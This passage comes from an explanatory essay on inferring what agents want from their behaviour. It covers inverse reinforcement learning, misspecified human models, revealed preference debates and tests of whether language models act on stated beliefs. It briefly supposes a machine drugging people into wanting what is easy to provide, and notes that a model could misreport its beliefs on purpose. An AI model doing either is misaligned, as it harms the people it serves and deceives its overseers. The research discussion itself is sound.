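Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Adding a few lines to that description produces either of the last two rows of the table, so those pairs are almost as short as any pair that fits can be. The second row differs from the first only by two changes of sign, so it is about as simple as the first.

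A simplicity prior can still favour one pair over another that is almost as short. Under the usual prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. No observation will change those odds, because every pair fits the behaviour perfectly. But differences this small depend on the programming language. One language may have a shorter command for finding a maximum, and another for finding a minimum. Control engineers, for example, already describe their controllers as minimising costs. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol 0, so they have to assume a "reasonable" language.

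They also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. The planner needs a lot of detail to describe a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of that difference for each person.

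The conjecture is plausible for people but probably false for some simpler agents. The shortest way to describe a chess program's moves may be to say that it searches for moves that lead to a win. The planner in the last row would then contain the intended planner and reward, so that row's pair and the intended pair would have nearly the same length. Simplicity still wouldn't favour the intended pair, and the problem with the sign would remain.

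Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the planner in the last row runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because you can use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

### Deciding what counts as an error

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. One is that people usually do things that help them get what they want, which rules out the perfect minimiser. Softmax choice is a much stricter assumption of the same kind.

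We also need such assumptions when someone interferes with the agent. If a drug changes a person's choices, the new behaviour is equally consistent with a rational person who has new desires and a person who has the same desires but can no longer act on them. A machine that accepted the first explanation could satisfy people by drugging them into wanting something easy to provide.

However, people don't always agree on what counts as an error. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about gambles in 1974, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An observer who relies on human judgements of rationality therefore has to decide whose judgements to use, and whether to ask for them before or after people have heard such arguments.

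### Learning the biases from data

If an observer knows what a person wants in some tasks, the observer can learn how the person plans from their behaviour in those tasks. The observer can then use this model of the person's planning to infer rewards in other tasks, provided the person has the same biases there. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The agents included an optimal one and five biased ones, such as one that looked only a few steps ahead and one that underestimated the risk of slipping. Each agent also had a noisy version.

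In the first method, a neural network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method, which used no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased behaviour. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the network to model optimal or softmax choice, and tried replacing it with an exact near-optimal planner. They scored each inferred reward by the true reward an agent would collect by maximising it, as a percentage of the best possible. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual agents.

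| Method | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 96% | 48% |

Without the near-optimal start, the second method scored only about 3 per cent, as one would expect if nothing rules out the perfect minimiser.

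Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate network outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. This held for agents without noise, where the exact planner did best even though it ignored their biases. The researchers suggest that an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, however odd its route. For noisy agents, the learned planners did far better than the exact one. The biases in this test therefore mattered less than wrong assumptions about noise. The result could differ in tasks where a biased agent never reaches its goal.

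*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but learns the step from behaviour to reward directly, without modelling the planner first.

### Looking inside the agent

The last reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be judging his hand from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging his hand from his confidence. She is rational in both cases, though the two rewards are exact opposites.

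If Alice were a program, the observer could read her code to find out whether she wants to win or lose. One version would compute the odds from the cards and call if she was likely to win. The other would compute them from Bob's manner and call if she was likely to lose. But the observer would have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a human brain has no labelled variables. Observing Alice when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but the observer would have to assume that she has the same desires and still plays sensibly.

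### Which modelling errors are harmless?

Every practical method assumes some planner, and the assumption is never exactly right for people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in this assumption matter when the observer has unlimited data. The agent has a reward R, and its true planner g produces the policy g(R). The observer assumes a planner f and finds a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). They count an error as harmless if R′ always has the same optimal policies as R or, by a stricter standard, always ranks all policies in the same order as R.

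| Assumed planner | Harmless for the optimal policies | Harmless for the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | No errors | Ranking unknown even without errors |
| Bayesian softmax | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the likeliest and every action is possible | A wrong noise level σ |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong σ, and other errors with no simple description | A wrong σ |

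A wrong σ is harmless because it multiplies the whole reward by a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if the expert's behaviour exactly fits some reward close to the true one, the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the expert would, apart from the usual estimation error. Many biases produce behaviour that doesn't exactly fit any such reward.

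A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can do much more damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They first remove harmless differences, such as shaping, and rescale both rewards to the same size. However small the error in the discount factor or transitions, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards.

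The two-state example shows why. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between A and B, and the observer assumes 0.91. A reward of zero fits, but so does a shaped reward that gives 91 for going from A to B, −9 for staying in B, −100 for going back and 0 for staying in A. At the assumed discount factor, these rewards cancel out. At the true one, going to B and staying there is worth 91 − 81 = 10, so the fitted reward implies a preference that the agent doesn't have. Scaling up these rewards would make that preference arbitrarily strong.

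Errors in the observer's transition probabilities have a similar effect. Rewards of 100 for finding a jam on the short cut and −100 for finding a clear road cancel out if the observer thinks jams happen half the time. If jams really happen 51 per cent of the time, these rewards add 2 to the value of the short cut.

Both examples need rewards that few observers would choose. If the reward may depend only on the state, the two-state agent that picks B with odds of 9 to 1 prefers B by 2.44σ at a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.5 gets 4.39σ, which is too large but has the right sign. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards can remove some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is among those allowed.

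They also prove that, for any continuous model of choice, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. For example, an agent that chooses B 50.1 per cent of the time slightly prefers B, while one that chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time slightly prefers A. Their measure treats these two agents as opposites because it rescales both preferences to full size. That is reasonable if a machine will maximise the fitted reward, since it would always choose the preferred state, however slight the preference. The reversal matters less to someone predicting what the agent will do.

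Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too show that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but they prove that under certain assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They also tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the assumptions include a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and that error is measured by the straight-line distance between rewards. By that measure, 0.001R and −0.001R are close together, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Both pairs of researchers agree about the worst case, so the remaining question is how often real biases resemble it.

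A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a hole lies between a person and two rewards. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward was larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one they prefer.

### Belief or desire?

Suppose someone takes an umbrella to work. She may hate getting wet, or she may think rain is likely. Let w be how bad it is to get wet, c the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, and q the probability she gives to rain. She takes the umbrella if qw > c.

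With c = 1, she takes the umbrella if q = 0.2 and w = 10, or if q = 0.8 and w = 2.5. In both cases qw = 2, so she is equally likely to take it even if her choices are partly random. If a trusted forecast then puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent, the woman who hates getting wet (w = 10) still takes the umbrella, since 0.2 × 10 = 2 is more than c, but the woman who had expected rain (w = 2.5) leaves it at home, since 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 is less than c.

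Economists usually separate beliefs from desires by looking at bets. Suppose a claim that pays £1 if it rains costs twice as much as one that pays £1 if it stays dry, and someone buys equal numbers of both. If an extra pound is worth the same to her in either weather, she must think rain is twice as likely as dry weather. But the value of money to her might depend on the weather, which economists call state-dependent utility. If she needs a taxi when it rains, an extra pound might be worth twice as much to her then, and the same purchase would imply that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely.

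In 2015, Echenique and Saito found a test for whether some beliefs and some concave utility of money can explain a list of such purchases, assuming that the utility doesn't depend on the state. Their condition, as Andrews states it, covers every list of pairs of payouts that meets two requirements. The first payout in each pair must be larger than the second, and each state and each purchase must appear as often among the larger payouts as among the smaller ones. Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the claim with the larger payout divided by the price of the claim with the smaller payout. For every such list, the product of these ratios must not exceed 1.

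To see why, let v be the utility of money and μ(s) the probability the buyer gives to state s. If she buys some of every claim and v is smooth, her best purchase on occasion t satisfies

μ(s) v′(xᵗ(s)) = λᵗ pᵗ(s),

where λᵗ is the value of an extra unit of money to spend. Under diminishing returns, v′ is no higher at the larger payout of each pair than at the smaller one. When we multiply these comparisons together, every μ and every λ cancels, leaving only the prices.

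The purchases that ruled out risk-averse expected utility for a fair coin, (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (5,1) at prices (2,3), fail this test too. Dividing the price of the larger payout by the price of the smaller one gives 2/1 for heads (5 versus 4) and 2/3 for tails (2 versus 1). The product of these ratios is 4/3, which exceeds 1, so no beliefs about the coin can explain the purchases. Letting the utility depend on the state wouldn't help either, because each pair compares payouts in the same state.

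By contrast, a single purchase of (4,2) at prices (2,1) passes, although no risk-averse person who thought the coin was fair would make it. A risk-averse buyer would have to think heads at least twice as likely as tails. This still assumes that money has the same value in both states.

Beliefs are easier to infer if the observer knows the utility. A person known to have w = 4 and c = 1 who takes an umbrella must think the chance of rain is at least a quarter. Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong applied this idea to professional tennis in 2025. They assumed that servers want to win and inferred the servers' beliefs from how they served.

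### When attention is costly

A person may also be misinformed because finding out more isn't worth the effort. Caplin and Dean devised a test for this in 2015, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) restate. The observer knows the utility at stake in several decision problems and how accurately the agent responds to the facts in each. The test determines whether a single assumption about how much effort attention takes can explain the agent's accuracy in all of them.

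Write J(α, U) for the expected utility of paying attention in manner α when the utility is U and the agent makes the best use of what it learns. If the agent chose α₁ in problem 1, α₂ in problem 2, and so on, each choice must have been worth its cost:

J(αₖ, Uₖ) − C(αₖ) ≥ J(αⱼ, Uₖ) − C(αⱼ).

When we add these inequalities around any cycle of problems, the costs cancel. Swapping attention strategies around the cycle therefore can't raise total expected utility. Caplin and Dean call this condition "no improving attention cycles".

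For example, suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and someone wins a prize for predicting which will come. She is right 60 per cent of the time when the prize is 1, and 90 per cent of the time when it is 10. Swapping her levels of attention would raise her expected prize by 0.3 in the first problem and lower it by 3 in the second, so a cost of attention can explain her choices. The extra attention must cost her between 0.3 and 3, in the same units as the prize. If she were instead right 90 per cent of the time for the small prize and 60 per cent for the large one, swapping would gain her 2.7 overall, and no cost of attention could explain her choices.

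Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy show that this condition is equivalent to the Afriat inequalities with every λ equal to 1. The manner of attention replaces the basket of goods, and the unknown cost replaces the unknown utility. If the λ's can vary, the condition becomes a version of GARP, which is easier to satisfy. The second forecaster then passes if a unit of utility counts at least ten times as much in the first problem as in the second. The test is therefore weaker when the observer knows less about how the stakes in different problems compare.

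### Predicting an agent with an unknown model of the world

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment if the observer knows its utility but not its beliefs. They assume that the agent maximises this utility according to its own model of the world, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has data.

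In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 0 leads to both a good outcome and good blood pressure for 20 per cent of all patients, and treatment 1 does so for 40 per cent. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

For the 40 per cent who would have had good blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing. For the other 60 per cent, the data don't show what the AI expects. It could believe that treatment 0 will work for between 20 and 80 per cent of all patients, and treatment 1 for between 40 and 100 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues build two models of the world that fit the data equally well, and treatment 0 is better in one while treatment 1 is better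 in the other.

If 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure anyway, only 10 per cent of outcomes would be unknown. Suppose the patients in that group for whom treatment 0 worked made up 20 per cent of all patients, and those for whom treatment 1 worked made up 80 per cent. The overall success rate would then be between 20 and 30 per cent for treatment 0 and between 80 and 90 per cent for treatment 1, so the observer could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. If the condition fails, some model of the world that fits the data makes the decision at least as good as the alternatives.

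They also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful. All these limits apply to an agent that optimises a known utility. If the agent is biased or its utility is unknown, the observer can rule out even less.

### Do language models act on their stated beliefs?

An observer can ask a language model what it believes, but the model may not act on its answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on medical cases. In one conversation they asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition. In a separate conversation they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

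Their test allows any utility that depends only on the action and the patient's true condition, and it assumes that the model tends to choose actions with higher expected utility. If the utility could also depend on the evidence, we could fit any behaviour by copying the utility from it, even if the model had no beliefs.

If a model acts approximately rationally on the probabilities it states, its decisions should meet two conditions. First, among patients for whom it states the same probability of illness, its decisions should be unrelated to who is ill. If it diagnoses the ill patients in that group more often than the healthy ones, it has used information that its stated probability leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better for ill patients. Yamin and colleagues prove that behaviour meeting both conditions is indistinguishable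 from that of an approximately rational agent who holds the stated beliefs. Such behaviour could still come from a model that misreports its beliefs on purpose.

They tested four models from 2025 on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The first prediction failed in all 16 combinations of model and condition. To measure the size of the failure, they took a prediction of the patient's condition that already used the model's stated probability and checked how much it improved when they added the model's decision.

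| Model | Average reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. The averages support this, but for heart disease the reduction was at least 9.9 per cent for every model. The second prediction fit the results better, and only Llama's results for fever clearly violated it.

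*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by telling models how likely an event must be before they should act. The models' actions varied as if they had an underlying degree of belief but, judged by their stated probabilities, they didn't always act at the threshold they were given. Stated probabilities were therefore a useful guide to the direction of a model's beliefs, but not always to the exact numbers.

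Such errors carry over to any utility inferred from stated beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) combines models' stated probabilities with their medical decisions to infer how they weigh different mistakes. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever its stated probability exceeds 20 per cent, and otherwise rules it out. If it acts on that probability, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it acts on a probability of 40 per cent when it states 20, the ratio is only 1.5.

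## Does a fitted utility tell us what the agent wants?

Suppose an observer avoids all these errors and finds a utility U that fits years of a shopper's purchases and predicts new ones. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what it means to say that the shopper has this utility.

| Reading | What "she has utility U" means | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist | She chooses as someone maximising U would | Choices that don't maximise U |
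| Interpretationist | Treating her as someone who pursues U is a compact and reliable way to predict her | A simpler description that predicts her equally well |
| Mentalist | Her mind ranks the options as U does, and this ranking causes her choices | Evidence that something else causes them |

### A summary of choices

Samuelson's early attempt to do without utility was behaviourist. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a worry that nobody could measure utility, which would leave economics on weak foundations.

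In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in that defence: that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

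One can accept the first claim without the second. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. The second claim also has the odd consequence that explaining softmax choice by hidden reasons and explaining it by plain error would count as the same theory, although the two explanations differ on whether a second, identical road benefits the driver.

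Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a more moderate defence. People choose out of habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation, and economists have applied the theory to rats and pigeons too. A theory that makes no claims about the causes of choice can cover all these cases, provided the choices are consistent. It also doesn't depend on any particular psychological theory being right. Thoma accepts that people have desires but denies that the preferences in an economist's model stand for them. An economist can therefore tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, and be describing her state of mind, without contradicting her own theory.

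The main objection is that a summary of choices can't explain them. If "she prefers the vegetarian dish" only means that she chooses it, then her preference can't be what caused her to choose it. The economist Ian Little answered in 1949, in a passage Thoma quotes, that a map of England explains the terrain even though cartographers draw it using only the terrain. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, also rejects the assumption that an explanation must name a cause. She treats explanation as unification, which means bringing many facts under a few patterns.

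This answers the charge of circularity, because the pattern covers many choices besides the one in question. But it doesn't identify the cause of those choices, which we sometimes need to know. A doctor who wants a patient to eat more meat has to know whether the patient avoids it because of taste, price or conscience.

### A real pattern

Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires.

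Dennett's best argument for the intentional stance is that an observer who doesn't take it misses something. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares. They would still miss that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Someone who knows that the broker wants the shares can predict that he will find another way if the phone is dead.

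In 1991 Dennett added a test for when a pattern is real: some description of the data must be shorter than an item-by-item list. A utility that merely copies the behaviour fails this test. A two-parameter utility that describes dozens of someone's choices passes, even if a few choices don't fit, because Dennett allows for noise. The test can therefore be applied to real shoppers, who rarely satisfy GARP exactly.

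David Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Lewis and Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter must be charitable and prefer an account under which the person's beliefs and desires make sense. Charity is another normative assumption that rules out the perfect minimiser, and behaviour can't confirm it.

Dennett accepts that two interpretations could attribute different beliefs and desires to an agent and predict its behaviour equally well, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them correct. That seems reasonable for a thermostat, but it is harder to accept for a person who can tell us why she did something.

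### A state of mind

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences in economics are "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank options, unlike a wish, and subjective because they rank the options as the agent understands them. They are total because they take in everything that affects her choice, even a whim, apart from her beliefs and what is available. If Jill ranks holidays only by how much she would enjoy them, the ranking is partial unless nothing else matters to her.

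Hausman's best argument is that economists' own practice requires this reading. In game theory, what a firm should do depends on how it ranks outcomes that its rival will choose between. A voter doesn't choose the winner of an election, but how she votes depends on whom she wants to win. If preferences were only patterns in a person's choices, she would have none between outcomes she never gets to choose. *How mindless is standard economics really?* also argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

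A behaviourist can reply that the voter's preference is the choice she would make if the decision were hers. Hausman answers that this reply attributes to her a disposition to choose one candidate if she believed the decision was hers, and he counts such a disposition as a mental state.

Dietrich and List argue that we should decide whether preferences and beliefs are real in the same way scientists decide what exists. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories can't be true without them. The best economic theories contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, and playing that role is at least a sign of being a mental state. So unless we have separate reasons to doubt those theories, we should accept that people really have such states, even if the model simplifies them.

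This argument supports only what every acceptable version of the theory has in common. The utilities that fit the three-visit example rank (4,1) and (1,4) differently, so the argument gives no reason to think that either ranking is in the shopper's mind. Few people satisfy GARP in demanding tests, which is also a reason to doubt the theory. Dietrich and List can reply that the model is an idealisation, like a physicist's model of a planet, but then how much of it corresponds to something real depends on how good an approximation it is.

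### Choices that follow a rule

In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen objected that people may choose as they do because of a norm, not because they like the result. He illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each prisoner is better off confessing, whatever the other does. But if both follow a code against betraying a partner, both stay silent and serve one year.

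Suppose also that each expects the other to stay silent, and that each would love to go free but won't betray his partner to do so. An observer who equates preference with choice must wrongly conclude that each would rather spend a year in prison than go free.

Hausman agrees with Sen that preferences aren't choices, but he would describe the prisoner differently. He takes a preference to be a total evaluation, which includes moral commitments, so the prisoner does prefer silence. The fitted utility then correctly represents the prisoner's preferences but doesn't measure how well off he is. Sen sees a danger in conflating preference with welfare, because economists go on to use the same utility to judge welfare.

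*Private and Public Preferences* makes a similar point about a man who joins a riot against the government. He reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism. It doesn't follow that he wants a new government, since he may have joined only because he thinks it dangerous to stay out.

In Sen's later example, a dinner guest takes an apple if the bowl holds two. If it holds only one, she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last. No strict preference between "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. In Dietrich and List's version, the guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone.

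An observer can restore consistency by describing the options more finely. "The last apple" and "an apple when another remains" become different options, and the agent ranks "nothing" between them. But her choices don't show that this is the right distinction. She might instead have avoided the apple on its own because she suspected that everybody else had rejected it, and her choices would be the same.

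The behaviourist can reply that more choices would settle the matter. A polite guest might take the last apple once her host had left the room, while a suspicious one would still leave it. This is a good reply where the observer can run such a test. Otherwise, the quickest way to find out is to ask the guest, but Gul and Pesendorfer exclude her answer as evidence. Dietrich and List see no principled reason to exclude it. They think there is a fact about why she left the apple, even if all the available choices fit both explanations.

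### Choices that rest on a mistake

Hausman's other objection is that choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences. Beck repeats an example of Thoma's in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about her next meal. If preferences were just choices, the observer wouldn't need to know what Sam believed.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists need some information about beliefs, but only to describe the options. In this example, Sam chose what she thought was avocado. Once the observer describes the options as Sam saw them, her preference can still be nothing more than her choice.

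This handles the wasabi example but gives up part of behaviourism's appeal. Two people can now make the same movements in front of the same food and count as having chosen different things, so an observer can no longer tell what someone chose just by watching. Hausman adds that we usually work out what people believe by making assumptions about what they want. If so, the behaviourist still relies on desires, although Thoma could answer that economists don't need to explain how we discover beliefs.

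### Coffee, tea and nerves

Thoma also argues that mentalists are wrong about where to find desires. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers its taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. This explanation involves two simple desires, one for the taste of coffee and one to stay calm.

To model someone who drinks coffee on some mornings and tea on others, an economist needs options such as "coffee on a morning with an important meeting", because her choices would contradict each other if the options were just "coffee" and "tea". To cover more mornings, the options must also specify how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, and whether she is late. The fitted preferences rank these detailed combinations, but Thoma sees little reason to think that people form attitudes to them before choosing. On a quiet morning,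 she just thinks that she would like some coffee.

Hausman replies that every application of the theory simplifies. To explain why Thoma had coffee one morning and tea the next, the economist needs to separate days with meetings from days without them but can ignore the milk. Hausman also points out that the problem affects behaviourists equally, because Thoma's actual choices are no more detailed than her desires. Nobody has observed her choosing between the detailed combinations.

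Thoma thinks a pattern of fitted preferences is useful evidence about simpler desires, though it doesn't describe them. Hausman thinks the preference is a real state of mind, but it already combines the desire for the taste with the desire for calm. On both accounts, an observer who knows only that she chose tea before a meeting can't tell how much each desire contributed, or even which desires she had.

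Functionalism, a more flexible form of mentalism, identifies a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. Beck argues that this keeps the advantages Thoma claims for behaviourism, because very different processes in people and pigeons could play the same role. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that functionalist hypotheses then amount to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. If that is right, functionalists and behaviourists differ mainly over what counts as an output. A functionalist can include what the guest says about the apple, while Gul and Pesendorfer count only what she takes.

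### Judging what is good for someone

Economists also use fitted utilities to decide whether a policy makes people better off. This works badly if people's choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge welfare from choices without finding a utility. In their view, choices deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

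They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that can affect a choice but shouldn't affect a judgement of welfare. Examples include the order of the options on a list and which one is the default. They then define

x P* y if the person never chooses y, under any condition, when x is available.

If x P* y, then replacing y with x is an improvement. Otherwise the planner may be unable to tell from the choices which is better. The Monday and Friday shopper bought each of her two baskets when she could have afforded the other, so P* doesn't rank them.

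P* never contains a cycle, however inconsistent the person's choices are. Suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and that she chooses from all three options. She can't choose b, because a P* b means she never chooses b when a is available. In the same way, b P* c rules out c, and c P* a rules out a. The proof assumes that the planner knows what she would choose from every finite set of options and that she always chooses something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion makes finer distinctions than P* without sometimes overruling a choice.

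They apply the idea to people whose choices depend on an arbitrary number they have just seen. For example, someone has 12 to spend on food and wine, each costing 1 a unit. After seeing a low number, she maximises f × w, where f is food and w is wine, and buys six units of each. After a high number, she maximises f × w² and buys four units of food and eight of wine. After a number in between, she buys between four and six units of food and spends the rest on wine.

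Moving her from nine units of food and three of wine to six of each is an improvement, because it raises both scores, from 27 to 36 and from 81 to 216. Moving her from there to five units of food and seven of wine raises one score and lowers the other, so P* does not rank the two. Any division of the 12 units with between six and eight units of wine counts as optimal. The range shrinks as the number's influence weakens, and if it has none, the method gives the standard answer.

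The planner still has to decide what belongs in the description of an option. If every detail counts, each option is available only once, so choices give no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so colour belongs to the option. But suppose someone picks cake over fruit at lunchtime, although that morning she would have picked fruit. If the options include "chosen by her at lunchtime", a planner can't provide them, because the planner would be the one choosing. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition, not part of the option, and accept that her two choices conflict.

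Mistakes are a greater difficulty. Sam has eaten wasabi when other food was available, so under P* nothing else on the table can count as strictly better for her than wasabi. Bernheim and Rangel let the planner exclude choices that people make when confused. But to know that Sam was confused, the planner has to know what she believed, which is the problem Hausman raised. Bernheim and Rangel want planners to state such exclusions openly and to justify them by objective criteria where possible.

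Other economists doubt that we can infer welfare from choices alone. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin point out that the available options may affect how someone feels as well as what she picks. A dieter who orders salad may be happier if there is no cake on the menu, although she would order the salad either way. We could watch whether she picks a restaurant without cake, but the set of restaurants she chooses from may also affect how she feels. Any conclusion about her welfare therefore needs an assumption that we can't test by observing her choices.

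A common response to inconsistent choices is to treat them as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* because it assumes that each of us contains a perfectly rational agent whose preferences are distorted by psychological errors. If there is no such agent, removing the errors may not leave a consistent set of preferences. P* itself avoids this criticism because it doesn't look for underlying preferences, but the criticism does apply to a planner who excludes choices to uncover someone's "true" aims.

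P* also doesn't rank an apple against nothing for Sen's guest, because she chose each when the other was available. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether giving her the last apple would make her better off. A host who knew that she had declined it only out of politeness would give it to her.
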